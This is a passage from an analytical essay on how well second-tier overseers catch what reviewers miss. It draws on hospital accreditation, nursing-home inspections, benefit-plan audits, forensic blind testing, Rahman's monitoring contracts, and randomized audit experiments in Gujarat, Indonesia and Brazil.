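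CMS names the physical environment, mostly fire safety, as the largest source of disparities between state and accreditor findings over the years. But in fiscal 2019 accreditors missed other kinds of deficiencies more often. State teams found serious building deficiencies in 31 hospitals, and accreditors missed them in 24. State teams also found serious deficiencies of other kinds, such as in infection control or patients' rights, in 31 hospitals, and accreditors missed them in 30. In fiscal 2020 the pattern reversed. Accreditors missed building deficiencies in all 17 hospitals that had them and other deficiencies in three out of six. That year's numbers are small because the pandemic cut inspections short after five months.

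All of these results come from small samples. If we treat the 48 hospitals as a random sample, the true rate behind the 88% could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 94%. Results for single accreditors are much less precise. DNV's disparity rate, for example, was 43% in 2019 (three of seven hospitals) and 67% in 2020 (six of nine). CMS says that smaller samples may lead to higher disparity rates, and illustrates this by comparing 12 misses in 77 inspections with 12 misses in 38. This is wrong as a general claim, because a random sample half the size would contain half as many misses on average. Smaller samples make the rate less precise, and the error can go in either direction.

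Finally, the comparison treats the state team as correct. If state inspectors wrongly call something serious, it counts against the accreditor, and a deficiency that both teams overlook isn't counted at all. CMS could have learned something about how often state teams miss problems by checking how many of the accreditors' serious findings the state teams also made, allowing for problems that had since been fixed. But the disparity rate doesn't credit accreditors for problems that they found and the state did not.

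Most of these caveats suggest that accreditors did better than the 88% implies, but they probably still didn't do well. Even if they missed only a third of serious deficiencies, they were missing many problems that could harm patients.

### How much state inspectors miss in nursing homes

Evidence on the state inspectors comes from nursing homes, where they are the first-tier reviewers. Federal law requires CMS to check at least 5% of each state's nursing home inspections every year. It has done so through comparative surveys, in which federal inspectors repeat the state's inspection within two months, and observational surveys, in which they accompany the state team and assess how it works. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, analysed six years of results in its 2008 report *Nursing Homes*.

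From fiscal 2002 to 2007, about 15% of the comparative surveys found that the state team had missed at least one deficiency at the most serious levels, where residents had come to actual harm or were in immediate jeopardy. About 70% found at least one missed deficiency at the next level down, where there was potential for more than minimal harm. State teams most often missed poor care, such as failures to prevent pressure sores or to make sure residents ate and drank enough.

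These percentages are shares of all comparative surveys, including those of homes with nothing serious to miss. The 15% is therefore more comparable to the hospital accreditors' 42% than to their 88%, though only loosely, because the two programmes define serious deficiencies differently. The nursing home results still show that state inspectors are an imperfect standard for judging accreditors. If state inspectors miss as much in hospitals, more than 48 of the 99 hospitals probably had serious deficiencies.

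The results also varied a lot between states. Nine states missed serious deficiencies in at least a quarter of their comparative surveys, while federal inspectors found no such misses in seven others. Some of this variation is probably chance. If a state has ten comparative surveys and no misses, the upper 95% limit on its miss rate is 26%, so a clean record in a small state is weak evidence of a low miss rate.

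In the observational surveys, federal observers helped to explain the misses by pointing to weak investigative skills and to state inspectors who gathered the right information but did not put it together into a finding. A repeat inspection can't show this, because the second team sees only the first team's citations and not how it worked. But observation is a poor way to count misses, because state inspectors might be more attentive with federal staff beside them. GAO had warned of this in 1999, when the great majority of federal checks were observational.

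In a 2009 follow-up, GAO sent questionnaires to state inspectors and the directors of their agencies. Some inspectors replied that their agency had a practice of not citing certain deficiencies, or of letting homes fix problems without a citation. In a comparative survey, a fault that an inspector saw and left out looks the same as one the inspector never noticed. The remedies differ, because better training will help an inspector who doesn't notice faults but not one whose manager deletes them.

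### Medicare's switch from repeating to watching

CMS had both kinds of evidence for nursing homes. For hospitals, it has now given up repeat inspections altogether.

According to CMS, disparity rates had been above an acceptable level for most types of facility since 2000 and had barely moved in recent years, despite annual feedback to the accreditors. From June 2018 to August 2019, CMS tried out direct observation in 17 states, at 30 inspections, 11 of them at acute care hospitals. State inspectors accompanied the accreditor's team and scored its work.

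The observers saw accreditors do several things that would make an inspection miss faults, according to CMS's final rule, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026). Some kept to a strict timetable even when they had found something that needed more investigation. Some worked through yes-or-no questions, which can miss subtle but systemic problems. Some accepted a staff member's word that the facility complied, without looking at documents or watching the work. When CMS observed accreditors as part of their applications for approval, it found one that checked the personnel files of a practical nurse and a phlebotomist but not those of any registered nurses, pharmacists or dietitians.

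These findings are useful because an accreditor who learns that its staff don't check what people tell them knows what to change. Learning only that it missed a deficiency in 42 hospitals would show that it has a problem, but not what to do about it.

CMS put the pilot on hold in August 2019 to assess what it had learned, and suspended repeat inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In fiscal 2024, it resumed only direct observation. Under the procedure in CMS's *Resuming Validation of Accrediting Organization Surveys* (2023), a contractor sends observers to a random sample of reaccreditation inspections, normally one observer for each of the accreditor's inspectors. The observers fill in a scoring worksheet but do not inspect the facility or assess whether it meets Medicare's conditions.

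In early 2024, CMS proposed using the two methods together, with an "outcome disparity rate" from repeat inspections and a "process disparity rate" from observation. The final rule of June 2026 dropped the repeat inspections. CMS (2026) says in a memo to state agencies that it will measure accreditors' performance by the process disparity rate, and that accreditors who do poorly will have to publish a plan of correction. The rule takes effect in June 2027, but ACHC, one of the nine accreditors, notes in *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026) that direct observation is already in use.

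The American Hospital Association describes the change as a way to reduce the burden on providers. A hospital that has just had a full inspection understandably doesn't want another within 60 days. People who commented on the proposal also argued that observation gives a more accurate and timely picture of how accreditors perform. It is certainly more timely, but the claim about accuracy is harder to accept, because an observer who does not assess the hospital has no independent list of deficiencies to compare with the accreditor's.

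A matrix in CMS's own proposal illustrated what observation alone can miss. It used fiscal 2018 data to sort Medicare's conditions by whether accreditors did well on process, outcome, both or neither. For six conditions, including emergency services and radiology, observers had no concerns about how accreditors worked, but state inspectors had found deficiencies that the accreditors had not found.

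Some of this evidence will remain available. For five of the six conditions, the data on outcomes came only from complaint surveys, in which inspectors investigate a specific allegation. CMS carried out 3,778 complaint surveys in fiscal 2021. But people complain about things they notice, such as rude staff or a long wait for a nurse, and few patients would notice a missing fire barrier. Complaint surveys therefore can't provide a miss rate for accredited hospitals as a whole.

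The scores from observation may also be too high. The visit is unannounced, but once it begins, an observer accompanies the accreditor's inspector all day. In the pilot, state inspectors could suggest improvements on the spot, which is good for the hospital but means the score partly reflects the observer's help. CMS could estimate these effects by repeating the inspection at a few of the hospitals where it had observed one, but the final rule does not use this comparison.

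No published results address these worries yet. CMS's 2025 report to Congress left the findings from direct observation to future reports, the next of which is due to cover 2022 to 2024. Readers won't be able to compare those findings with the old 42%. If accreditors score 90% on the new worksheets, they may have improved, or CMS may have stopped measuring what they did poorly.

### Benefit-plan audits and firms with a clean "Pass"

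The hospital and nursing home studies measure what first-tier reviewers miss, while a US Department of Labor study concerns the second tier. Employers' pension and other benefit plans generally need an annual audit if they have more than 100 participants. The accounting firm that does this audit must undergo peer review every three years. Another firm reviews its system of quality control and a sample of its engagements, including at least one benefit plan audit. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main body, oversees the peer review programme.

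For the U.S. Department of Labor's *Audit Quality Study* (2023), the Department's accountants reviewed a random sample of 307 audits for the 2020 plan year. Like peer reviewers, they checked the audit reports and work papers against the AICPA's guide and did not go back to the plans to redo the audits. They found major deficiencies in 105 audits. The sample included more audits by firms with small plan practices than a simple random draw would have. After weighting for this, the Department estimated that 30% of all plan audits had major deficiencies, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.

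Of the 105 deficient audits, 96 came from firms that had received a clean "Pass" in their latest peer review. The Department concluded that peer review is ineffective at identifying deficient plan audits.

Nearly every firm passes peer review, so we would expect most deficient audits to come from firms with a Pass. Of the 307 audits, 295 came from firms with a Pass, ten from firms with a "Pass with Deficiencies" and two from firms with no peer review. No firm had failed. If the rating had nothing to do with audit quality, about 101 of the 105 deficient audits would come from firms with a Pass. The actual number was 96, or 91%, compared with 99% of the other audits.

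A client learns little from hearing that a firm has a Pass. In the sample, 34% of all audits were deficient, compared with just under 33% of those by firms with a Pass. A "Pass with Deficiencies" does seem to be a warning, since seven of the ten audits by firms with that rating were deficient, but so few firms get one that it helps hardly any clients. A client would learn much more from the number of plans the firm audits. The deficiency rate was 70% at firms that audited one or two plans and 17% at firms that audited 100 or more.

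None of this measures the peer reviewers' sensitivity, because a peer reviewer might have looked at a different plan audit from the one the Department chose, possibly from a different year. Peer reviewers had probably never opened some of the 96 deficient audits.

According to the Department, the AICPA's main reply is that a Pass is a judgment about the firm's practice as a whole, so one bad audit, in a field that may be a small part of the firm's business, may not justify a lower rating. Peer reviewers tell the firm's leaders about faults in particular audits but do not include them in the overall report.

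This is a reasonable defence of the peer reviewers, but it makes the rating look worse. Suppose that 40 of 100 firms do bad plan audits and that peer reviewers spot all 40. If they judge only four of these cases serious enough to affect the whole firm's rating, 96 firms will get a Pass, and 36 of those (37.5%) will do bad plan audits. A client who picks at random from the firms with a Pass is barely better off than one who picks from all 100. Although the reviewers' sensitivity is perfect, they lose almost all of the information when they combine their findings into a single grade.

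Someone has to review the same files again to find out whether peer reviewers notice what they should. Comparing overall deficiency rates is not enough, because two reviewers can each fault 30% of audits and disagree about which ones. In 2014 the AICPA approved an oversight programme of this general kind, to check that peer reviewers were identifying all the material issues in the plan audits they reviewed. The Department says the programme improved the reviewers' knowledge of the subject.

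The Department's recommendations mostly address the lost information. It wants the AICPA to disclose when a peer reviewer has found deficiencies in a firm's plan audits, and to require a separate review of a sample of those audits with its own rating. This seems right. The firm's leaders already receive the findings, so disclosing them would take little extra work, although firms might then dispute each one more forcefully with their peer reviewers.

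The Department's previous study, published in 2015, looked at 400 audits for the 2011 plan year and estimated a deficiency rate of 39%, nine percentage points higher than in the later study. The share of deficient audits with five or more deficient areas also fell, from about half to about a tenth. Part of the improvement may have come from a change in which firms do the audits. The number of firms auditing plans fell from 7,330 to 4,300, and most of those that left had audited only a few plans. At firms with 100 or more plans, the estimated deficiency rate rose from 12% to 17%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

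In the 2015 study, 194 of the 234 deficient audits (83%) came from firms with a clean peer review. The share rose to 91% in the later study, mostly because that study drew far more of its audits from firms with large plan practices, which almost always pass peer review. The share was the same in both studies among firms with three to five plans (85%) and firms with 25 to 99 plans (96%). It moved by only a few points in the other groups with fewer than 100 plans, so on this measure peer review got neither better nor worse.

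### Planted errors in a forensic laboratory

Repeating the work is an inefficient way to measure sensitivity when faults are rare. State teams had to inspect 99 hospitals to find 48 with serious deficiencies. If only 2% of hospitals had serious deficiencies, the teams would have needed about 2,400 inspections to find the same number. At the home health agencies, 84 repeat inspections found eight faulty agencies, which is too few to estimate sensitivity well.

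A planted-error test avoids this problem because every planted fault is a usable case. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, runs one of the best-known programmes of such tests. Its analysts are comparable to first-tier reviewers because they draw conclusions from fingerprints, bullets or blood samples that others rely on. Forensic laboratories usually use open proficiency tests, in which analysts know they are being tested and can be as careful as they like.

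The quality division of a forensic laboratory in Houston makes up cases with known answers and submits them as ordinary police work. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues describe the programme in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2020). Between 2015 and 2018, the division submitted 973 blind samples in fields that included toxicology, drugs, firearms and fingerprints. The analysts completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests. Most such tests can therefore go unrecognised, even when everyone in the laboratory knows that the programme exists.

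The results so far suggest that serious errors are uncommon, but the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 blind cases that led to 570 conclusions, none of which the laboratory judged unsatisfactory. However, examiners called the result inconclusive in about 40% of the comparisons where the true answer was a match or an exclusion. A laboratory can reasonably prefer an inconclusive result to a false match that helps convict someone. But if a reviewer's job is to find faults, an inconclusive result on a faulty item is a miss unless someone follows it up.

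The 570 conclusions are also weaker evidence than 570 independent ones would be, because they come from 51 cases, and conclusions within a case share an examiner and a set of evidence. If all 570 were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of unsatisfactory conclusions at about 0.5%. If we count cases instead, the limit is nearly 6% of cases.

Planted cases also have to resemble real ones. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) used software to score the clarity of 376 planted fingerprints from 0 to 100. The scores averaged about 53, and the prints were spread fairly evenly from good to very poor. Examiners made no false identifications, though they did make other kinds of error, and they were more accurate on clearer prints. If the laboratory had planted only clear prints, it would have overestimated how well its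 examiners do on difficult ones.

A planted-error test measures reviewers' sensitivity, which an overseer can use to correct the fault rate found in an ordinary random sample. The test alone doesn't show how common real faults are. None of the hospital, nursing home or benefit-plan programmes has published such a sensitivity for its own second-tier reviewers.

Planting errors would be difficult in a hospital, because a tester shouldn't create real hazards, such as a blocked fire exit, to see whether an inspector notices them. In auditing, a tester could hardly put false entries in a real company's books, but could remove a key piece of evidence from a copy of a finished audit file and give that copy to an inspector who had not seen the file. Planting errors is easier still with AI reviewers, because a tester can copy and alter their inputs freely.

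## Whether the chance of a second check improves the first: models and randomized experiments

A second tier that examines 5% of reviews corrects few errors itself. Most of its value must come from making first-tier reviewers more careful with all their work, including the 95% that nobody examines. Economists have modelled this effect for decades but have seldom tested it on reviewers. The closest test was in the Indian state of Gujarat, on firms that audit factories' pollution.

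### When careless work does not pay

Suppose a reviewer can save effort worth c by working carelessly. The second tier checks a share q of reviews, notices careless work with sensitivity s, and imposes a penalty F when it does. A reviewer who cares only about money will do the work properly if

q × s × F > c

Suppose an auditor can save $2,000 by skipping a tedious test. If inspectors check 5% of audits, notice half of the skipped tests and impose a penalty of $100,000, the average penalty for skipping the test is 0.05 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $2,500, which is more than the auditor saves. If inspectors noticed only 30% of skipped tests, the average penalty would be $1,500, and the auditor would come out $500 ahead on average by skipping the test.

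Because the three factors multiply, an overseer who can't afford more checks can get the same deterrence from better inspectors or larger penalties. Larger penalties seem cheapest, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out in a 1968 model of crime and punishment, but nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth, and an overseer may hesitate to ruin someone over one skipped test.

The condition can be harder to meet for reviewers than for other workers. A builder who uses too little gravel leaves a thin road every time, but an auditor who signs without looking is wrong only when the accounts contain a fault. Suppose one client in 20 has a serious fault, and inspectors can recognise a careless audit only by the fault it missed. The average cost of skipping the test then falls from $2,500 to $125, and the penalty would have to exceed $1.6 million to deter auditors from skipping it. File review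 solves part of this problem, because an inspector can criticise a missing test even if the accounts were right. It doesn't help much if the auditor writes up a test that never took place.

People also respond differently to monitoring. Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues experiments, summarises one by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), who varied how often an employer monitored its staff's calls. Some employees cheated much more when monitoring fell, as the condition predicts, but many did not. According to the summary, those who cheated more tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring. Checks therefore don't improve the work of reviewers who would have been careful anyway, and an overseer can't easily tell in advance who they are.

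### Why checks should be unpredictable, and why checking everything is wasteful

With a penalty of $100,000 and a sensitivity of 50%, the auditor in the example will do the test if the chance of a check is above 4%. Inspectors who draw 64 of 1,000 audits at random give each audit a 6.4% chance of being checked, which is enough.

Auditors can partly predict risk-based selection, and it can leave the chance of a check below the threshold for some audits. In the earlier example, if inspectors draw 48 of the 200 risky audits and 16 of the other 800, each of those 800 has only a 2% chance of a check. An auditor who knows that a client looks safe can then skip the test. Drawing 24 risky audits and 40 others instead gives chances of 12% and 5%, which deters carelessness in both groups.

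In this simple model, checks beyond the threshold deter no more carelessness, even though examining all 1,000 audits would cost about 20 times as much as examining 50. Real auditors differ in how much effort they could save and in how likely they think a check is, so checking somewhat more than the threshold makes sense, though each further check probably deters fewer auditors.

So far the inspectors have followed a plan. In an inspection game, the inspector also has motives, and each side chooses its best response to the other. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir survey these games in *Inspection Games* (2002). If everyone is careful, the inspector would rather not spend resources on checking. If the inspector stops checking, people become careless and checking is worthwhile again, so the only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable.

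Suppose a check costs the inspector $10,000, catching a careless audit is worth $200,000 to the inspector, and a check detects carelessness in half of the careless audits examined. Checking then breaks even when 10% of audits are careless, so in the stable outcome 10% are careless and the inspector checks 4% of all audits. Doubling the penalty would not reduce carelessness, because the inspector would respond by checking only 2%.

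An inspector who can commit to a plan does much better. Announcing a 5% rate and sticking to it removes the reason to be careless, even though the checks will then find almost nothing and look like a waste of money. The law that requires the PCAOB to inspect the largest firms every year is such a commitment, since the Board can't easily stop when results are good.

Economists reached similar conclusions about contracts. In Townsend's 1979 model of costly verification, a lender can pay to check what a borrower reports. The lender doesn't need to check a borrower who reports enough money to repay in full, since nobody gains by claiming to have more than they do. Mookherjee and Png showed in 1989 that even for reports of too little money to repay, random checks are generally better than certain ones, because checking only some reports can deter lying at a lower cost. In their model, it also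 helps to reward people whom a check shows to have been honest, because liars then have more to lose. This is useful when the overseer can't impose large penalties.

More checking can make people less careful. Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, consider an employer who cuts pay sharply once the observed rate of shirking passes a critical level. Suppose an audit firm loses its licence if more than 10% of the audits examined are bad. If 8% of its audits are bad and inspectors examine ten, the firm has about a 19% chance of losing its licence. Halving its rate of bad audits would cut that chance to 6%, so the firm has a strong reason to improve. If inspectors examine 1,000 of a very large firm's audits, the chance is already only about 1%, and the firm has little to gain from improving. A single pass mark for a whole firm, like the one in accountants' peer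 review, could have this effect.

### Giving reviewers something to find

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether the reviewer did the work. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) designed a contract for cases where monitoring takes effort and only the monitor sees the result.

In the working-paper version, Rahman (2010) explains the idea with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night and report any mismatch. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, Bob will make whichever report earns the bonus without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

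In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which kind of night it is without counting, so he counts. He can't protect himself by always reporting a mismatch, because he would lose his wage on every night that Ann took nothing.

Rahman's formal model has a worker, a monitor and an owner who occasionally tells the worker in secret to shirk. Without these instructions, if the worker always worked, the monitor could report "working" every time without looking, and once the monitor stopped looking, the worker would have no reason to work. The owner therefore has to order some shirking to keep the monitor looking and deter the worker from shirking at other times.

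The owner can't make those violations arbitrarily rare, because rarer violations require larger rewards and there is usually some limit on what the owner can pay. Suppose that looking costs the monitor $10 worth of effort and that the owner orders shirking 5% of the time. The owner pays $10.53 for a correct report of work and $200 for a correct report of shirking. A monitor who looks earns $20 on average, or $10 after subtracting the cost of effort. A monitor who doesn't look also earns $10 on average, either by always reporting work or by always reporting shirking. Slightly higher payments make looking the best choice. If the owner orders shirking only 1% of the time, the reward for reporting it correctly has to rise to $1,000.

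This contract also deals with the worry that every monitor needs another monitor. According to Rahman, an overseer has to prevent only those shortcuts that change the pattern of the monitor's reports. A shortcut that produces the same pattern as full monitoring, whatever the workers do, catches just as many violations.

The contract's main weakness is collusion. If the worker tells the monitor about the secret instruction, the monitor can collect the reward without looking. Rahman accepts this and leaves it as a separate problem. In practice, the people who plant the violations must be able to keep them secret from the people they are testing.

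The US Transportation Security Administration uses a version of this idea at airports. It superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens, which gives them a reason to keep looking even though real bombs are extremely rare. The blind cases in Houston's forensic laboratory measure its analysts' errors and could have a similar effect on them.

Planted faults also solve the problem that, when real faults are rare, an auditor can skip the check and still usually be right. If an overseer planted a fault in 3% of an auditor's cases, an auditor who never looked would miss all of them. With a penalty of $100,000 per miss, not looking would cost the auditor an average of $3,000 per case, more than the $2,000 it saves, no matter how rare real faults were.

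### Rechecking pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor's team visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

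There were good reasons to distrust the old audit system. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator could take away an auditor's certificate for false reports, but it largely ignored the reports because it thought they were unreliable.

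The experiment covered all 473 factories eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 of them under the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so factories could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work.
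- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew about the 20% chance but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

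These repeat readings, which Duflo and colleagues call backchecks, are a form of re-performance. To compare the two systems, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of factories under the old system near the end of the second year. The auditors there did not know their readings might be checked, and the results did not affect their pay.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney gas, but repeat readings found 59% of factories over the limit. Of the auditors' figures, 73% fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions, so the auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

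Across all pollutants, the share of readings that met the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the repeat readings. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. About 30% of factories in each group submitted no audit in a given year, but the reduction is still 19 points after adjusting for the kinds of factory that submitted reports. Some false reporting remained under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

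Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors. It didn't come from making auditors richer either, since a firm could have spent the extra money on better work for all its clients.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in factories under the new system than in the control group. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was small and not statistically significant. A few very dirty factories in the control group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

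The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where they found it at under one and a half times the limit. The second tier's effect on pollution therefore depended on the regulator being willing to punish at least some factories.

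### How much the repeat readings contributed

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The 80% reduction is therefore the effect of the whole package, not of repeating 20% of readings by itself. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditors' main reason to lie and may account for much of the reduction. Without them, the repeat readings might have had little effect, because a reputation for leniency would still have brought in clients.

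Some evidence suggests that the repeat readings mattered, although it does not come from random assignment. When accuracy began to affect auditors' pay at the start of the second year, reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, while the old system showed no such jump. Auditors could earn the accuracy bonus only because the repeat readings provided a measure of accuracy, so this is evidence for the combined effect of checks and pay.

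The other evidence comes from auditors working under the old system near the end of the experiment. Those whose clients had recently had a repeat reading became more accurate at other factories, apparently because they realised that somebody might check them there too. Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative, but it is the study's closest evidence on the effect of checks alone, because clients still chose and paid these auditors.

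The bonus alone was probably too small to explain the improvement. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per factory, while falling from the top pay group to the bottom one cost 17,500 per audit. An auditor who invented every reading would therefore have saved more than the lost bonus. Auditors also reported higher pollution under the new system in the first year, before accuracy affected their pay. They may have feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme, or they may have been more willing to do the job once somebody paid its full cost.

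Duflo and colleagues connect their design to Rahman's, in which an owner who wants to test a monitor has to vary something secretly. Pollution already varies from day to day and from factory to factory, so an auditor can't guess a reading accurately enough to match the repeat reading and has to measure it. Most auditors of company accounts, by contrast, can give a favourable opinion without looking and will usually be right.

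The benefits of the package seem to have exceeded its cost. By a rough estimate, it cost $1,300 per factory, including what the factories spent on pollution equipment, and the benefits of cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and the people who recheck them might learn to collude over a longer period.

### Raising the risk of an audit in Indonesia and Brazil

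Two other experiments changed only the chance of a government audit, which makes the audit's effect easier to isolate. But the people subject to audit did work such as building roads and buying supplies, and did not review anyone else's work.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a central government audit. Olken randomly chose some villages and told them, before construction began, that auditors would certainly come. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so officials risked public embarrassment and, at least in theory, prosecution.

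To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig holes in the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained. He used other surveys to establish local prices and wages, then compared what each road should have cost with what the village claimed to have spent. The engineers also built four short test roads to see how much material normally disappears without theft.

In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, about 28% of the money for the main road materials and labour was missing, compared with 19% in villages where an audit was certain. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points, though estimates range from five to nine depending on the method, and some are not statistically significant.

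The improvement seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a check can improve work before anyone corrects anything.

Yet about a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found some problem in 90% of villages, but mostly missing receipts or breaches of purchasing procedure, which rarely prove theft. Villages with poor scores for paperwork did have more money missing, so the auditors' findings reflected a real problem, but one they could not easily punish. In villages with an audit and an election for village head in the next two years, only about 6% of the money was missing. A village head facing an election soon has more to lose from a bad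 report.

In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2011) tested a smaller change in Brazil, closer to what most overseers could afford. They and the federal audit agency randomly chose 120 municipalities and told their mayors that 30 of the municipalities would be audited a year later, a 25% risk compared with about 5% a year elsewhere.

The higher risk reduced the share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption by about 15 percentage points and the share of audited money involved in corruption by about 10 points. Nearly all the improvement came from purchases in which officials could restrict which suppliers competed. Zamboni and Litschig, unlike Olken, relied on what the government's auditors found, so some of the reduction could be due to officials hiding corruption better.

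The same increase in risk had no detectable effect on local health services, even though patients reported clinics closed during opening hours and absent doctors. Zamboni and Litschig point to two differences between purchasing and health services. Corrupt purchasing can lead to fines and prison, while health workers who shirk can at most lose their jobs. Purchasing also leaves documents at every step, whereas an auditor can't prove a patient's report that the clinic was shut last month if the staff disagree. In the deterrence condition, q rose by the same amount in both cases, but s and F were much lower for health services.

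A third programme, which pays cash to poor families, showed no effect for a different reason. Officials and families were mostly following the rules already, perhaps because neighbours can easily see who is poor and how many children they have.

People respond to the risk they perceive, which can differ from the official one. Another study of Brazil's audits, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that past audits also affected corruption in neighbouring municipalities. Mayors plausibly revise their estimate of the risk when they see auditors nearby. An overseer may therefore get more deterrence from the same number of checks by making sure other reviewers hear about them.

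These experiments support the idea that people take more care when somebody may check their work, the penalty is real and the evidence will withstand challenge. An audit inspectorate can't use them to predict how much more sensitive its auditors will become. An engineer can measure the gap that stolen gravel leaves in a road, but two competent accountants can disagree about whether an auditor gathered enough evidence.

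### When the threat of a check fails

No amount of checking will prevent carelessness if penalties are too weak. If carelessness saves a reviewer $2,000 and the average penalty after a check is $1,500, the reviewer will be careless even when a check is certain. The overseer should then spend money on proving faults and enforcing penalties before paying for a larger sample. The people responsible for penalties must also be willing to apply them. Zamboni and Litschig describe an Indian programme in which an outside organisation recorded whether nurses came to work. Absence fell at first, but within 18 months the programme had no effect because its administrators had undermined it.

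Predictable selection lets people be careful only where they expect to be checked. Leaked inspection lists are the extreme case, but people can also exploit what inspectors habitually ignore. The Indonesian auditors did not look at who got jobs on the road projects, and officials' relatives got more of those jobs in villages that expected an audit. Hiring relatives is not always corrupt, but the increase suggests that some officials replaced one kind of favour with another. The PCAOB sometimes selects simple, routine audit areas for inspection, which is a sensible precaution against this.

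Deterrence also fails when reviewers miss faults because they don't know how to find them. The deterrence condition assumed that careful reviewers are never penalized. If inspectors also fault a share f of the careful work they check, the reward for taking care is only q × (s − f) × F. With the earlier numbers, if inspectors fault 50% of careless audits and 10% of careful ones, care is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × $100,000 = $2,000, which just covers the cost of the effort. If an auditor lacks the training to do the test properly, inspectors may fault half of the audits whether or not the auditor takes care, and care is then worth nothing to the auditor, however large the penalty.

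Gujarat was a favourable case in this respect, because the auditors knew how to measure pollution and had been choosing not to. The hospital inspectors who worked through yes-or-no questions may have been doing exactly what their employer, the accreditor, asked. Threatening the inspectors would not have improved the questions, though penalising the accreditor might have led it to write better ones.

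## What inspections of public-company auditors have changed: observational studies and published results

Nobody has run an experiment like the one in Gujarat on auditors of company accounts. Every auditor of a US public company is subject by law to PCAOB inspection, so researchers have no uninspected American firms to compare against. Inspections also began alongside the other reforms that Congress passed after Enron, any of which could have improved audits. Researchers have therefore looked for settings where inspectors had access to some auditors but not others, or criticised some more than others.

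### Foreign auditors with and without inspections

Some foreign governments have barred the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in their countries, even those with SEC-registered clients. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began.

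Countries that keep American inspectors out may differ from other countries in many ways, but a lasting difference should have been visible before inspections began. Any other explanation would therefore have to involve a change that affected only one group at about the time inspections began. A new local regulator is an obvious possibility, but Lamoreaux found the effect both in countries that had an audit regulator and in countries that didn't.

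Both the threat of an inspection and the inspection itself can affect an auditor's work. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, tried to isolate the effect of the inspection itself. They studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. After the PCAOB first inspected the auditor, these companies' audits improved beyond the gains already made under the threat of inspection. The PCAOB had no authority over these clients, so this is the kind of spillover that an overseer with a small sample needs.

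Inspections can also change how much investors trust a company's accounts. *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff, 2015 draft) compared similar companies within the same country, some whose auditors the PCAOB had inspected and some whose auditors had no SEC-registered clients. None of the companies was itself subject to American regulation. The PCAOB took an average of 863 days to publish its reports on the inspected auditors, so Shroff could separate the effect of the inspection from the effect of publishing the report.

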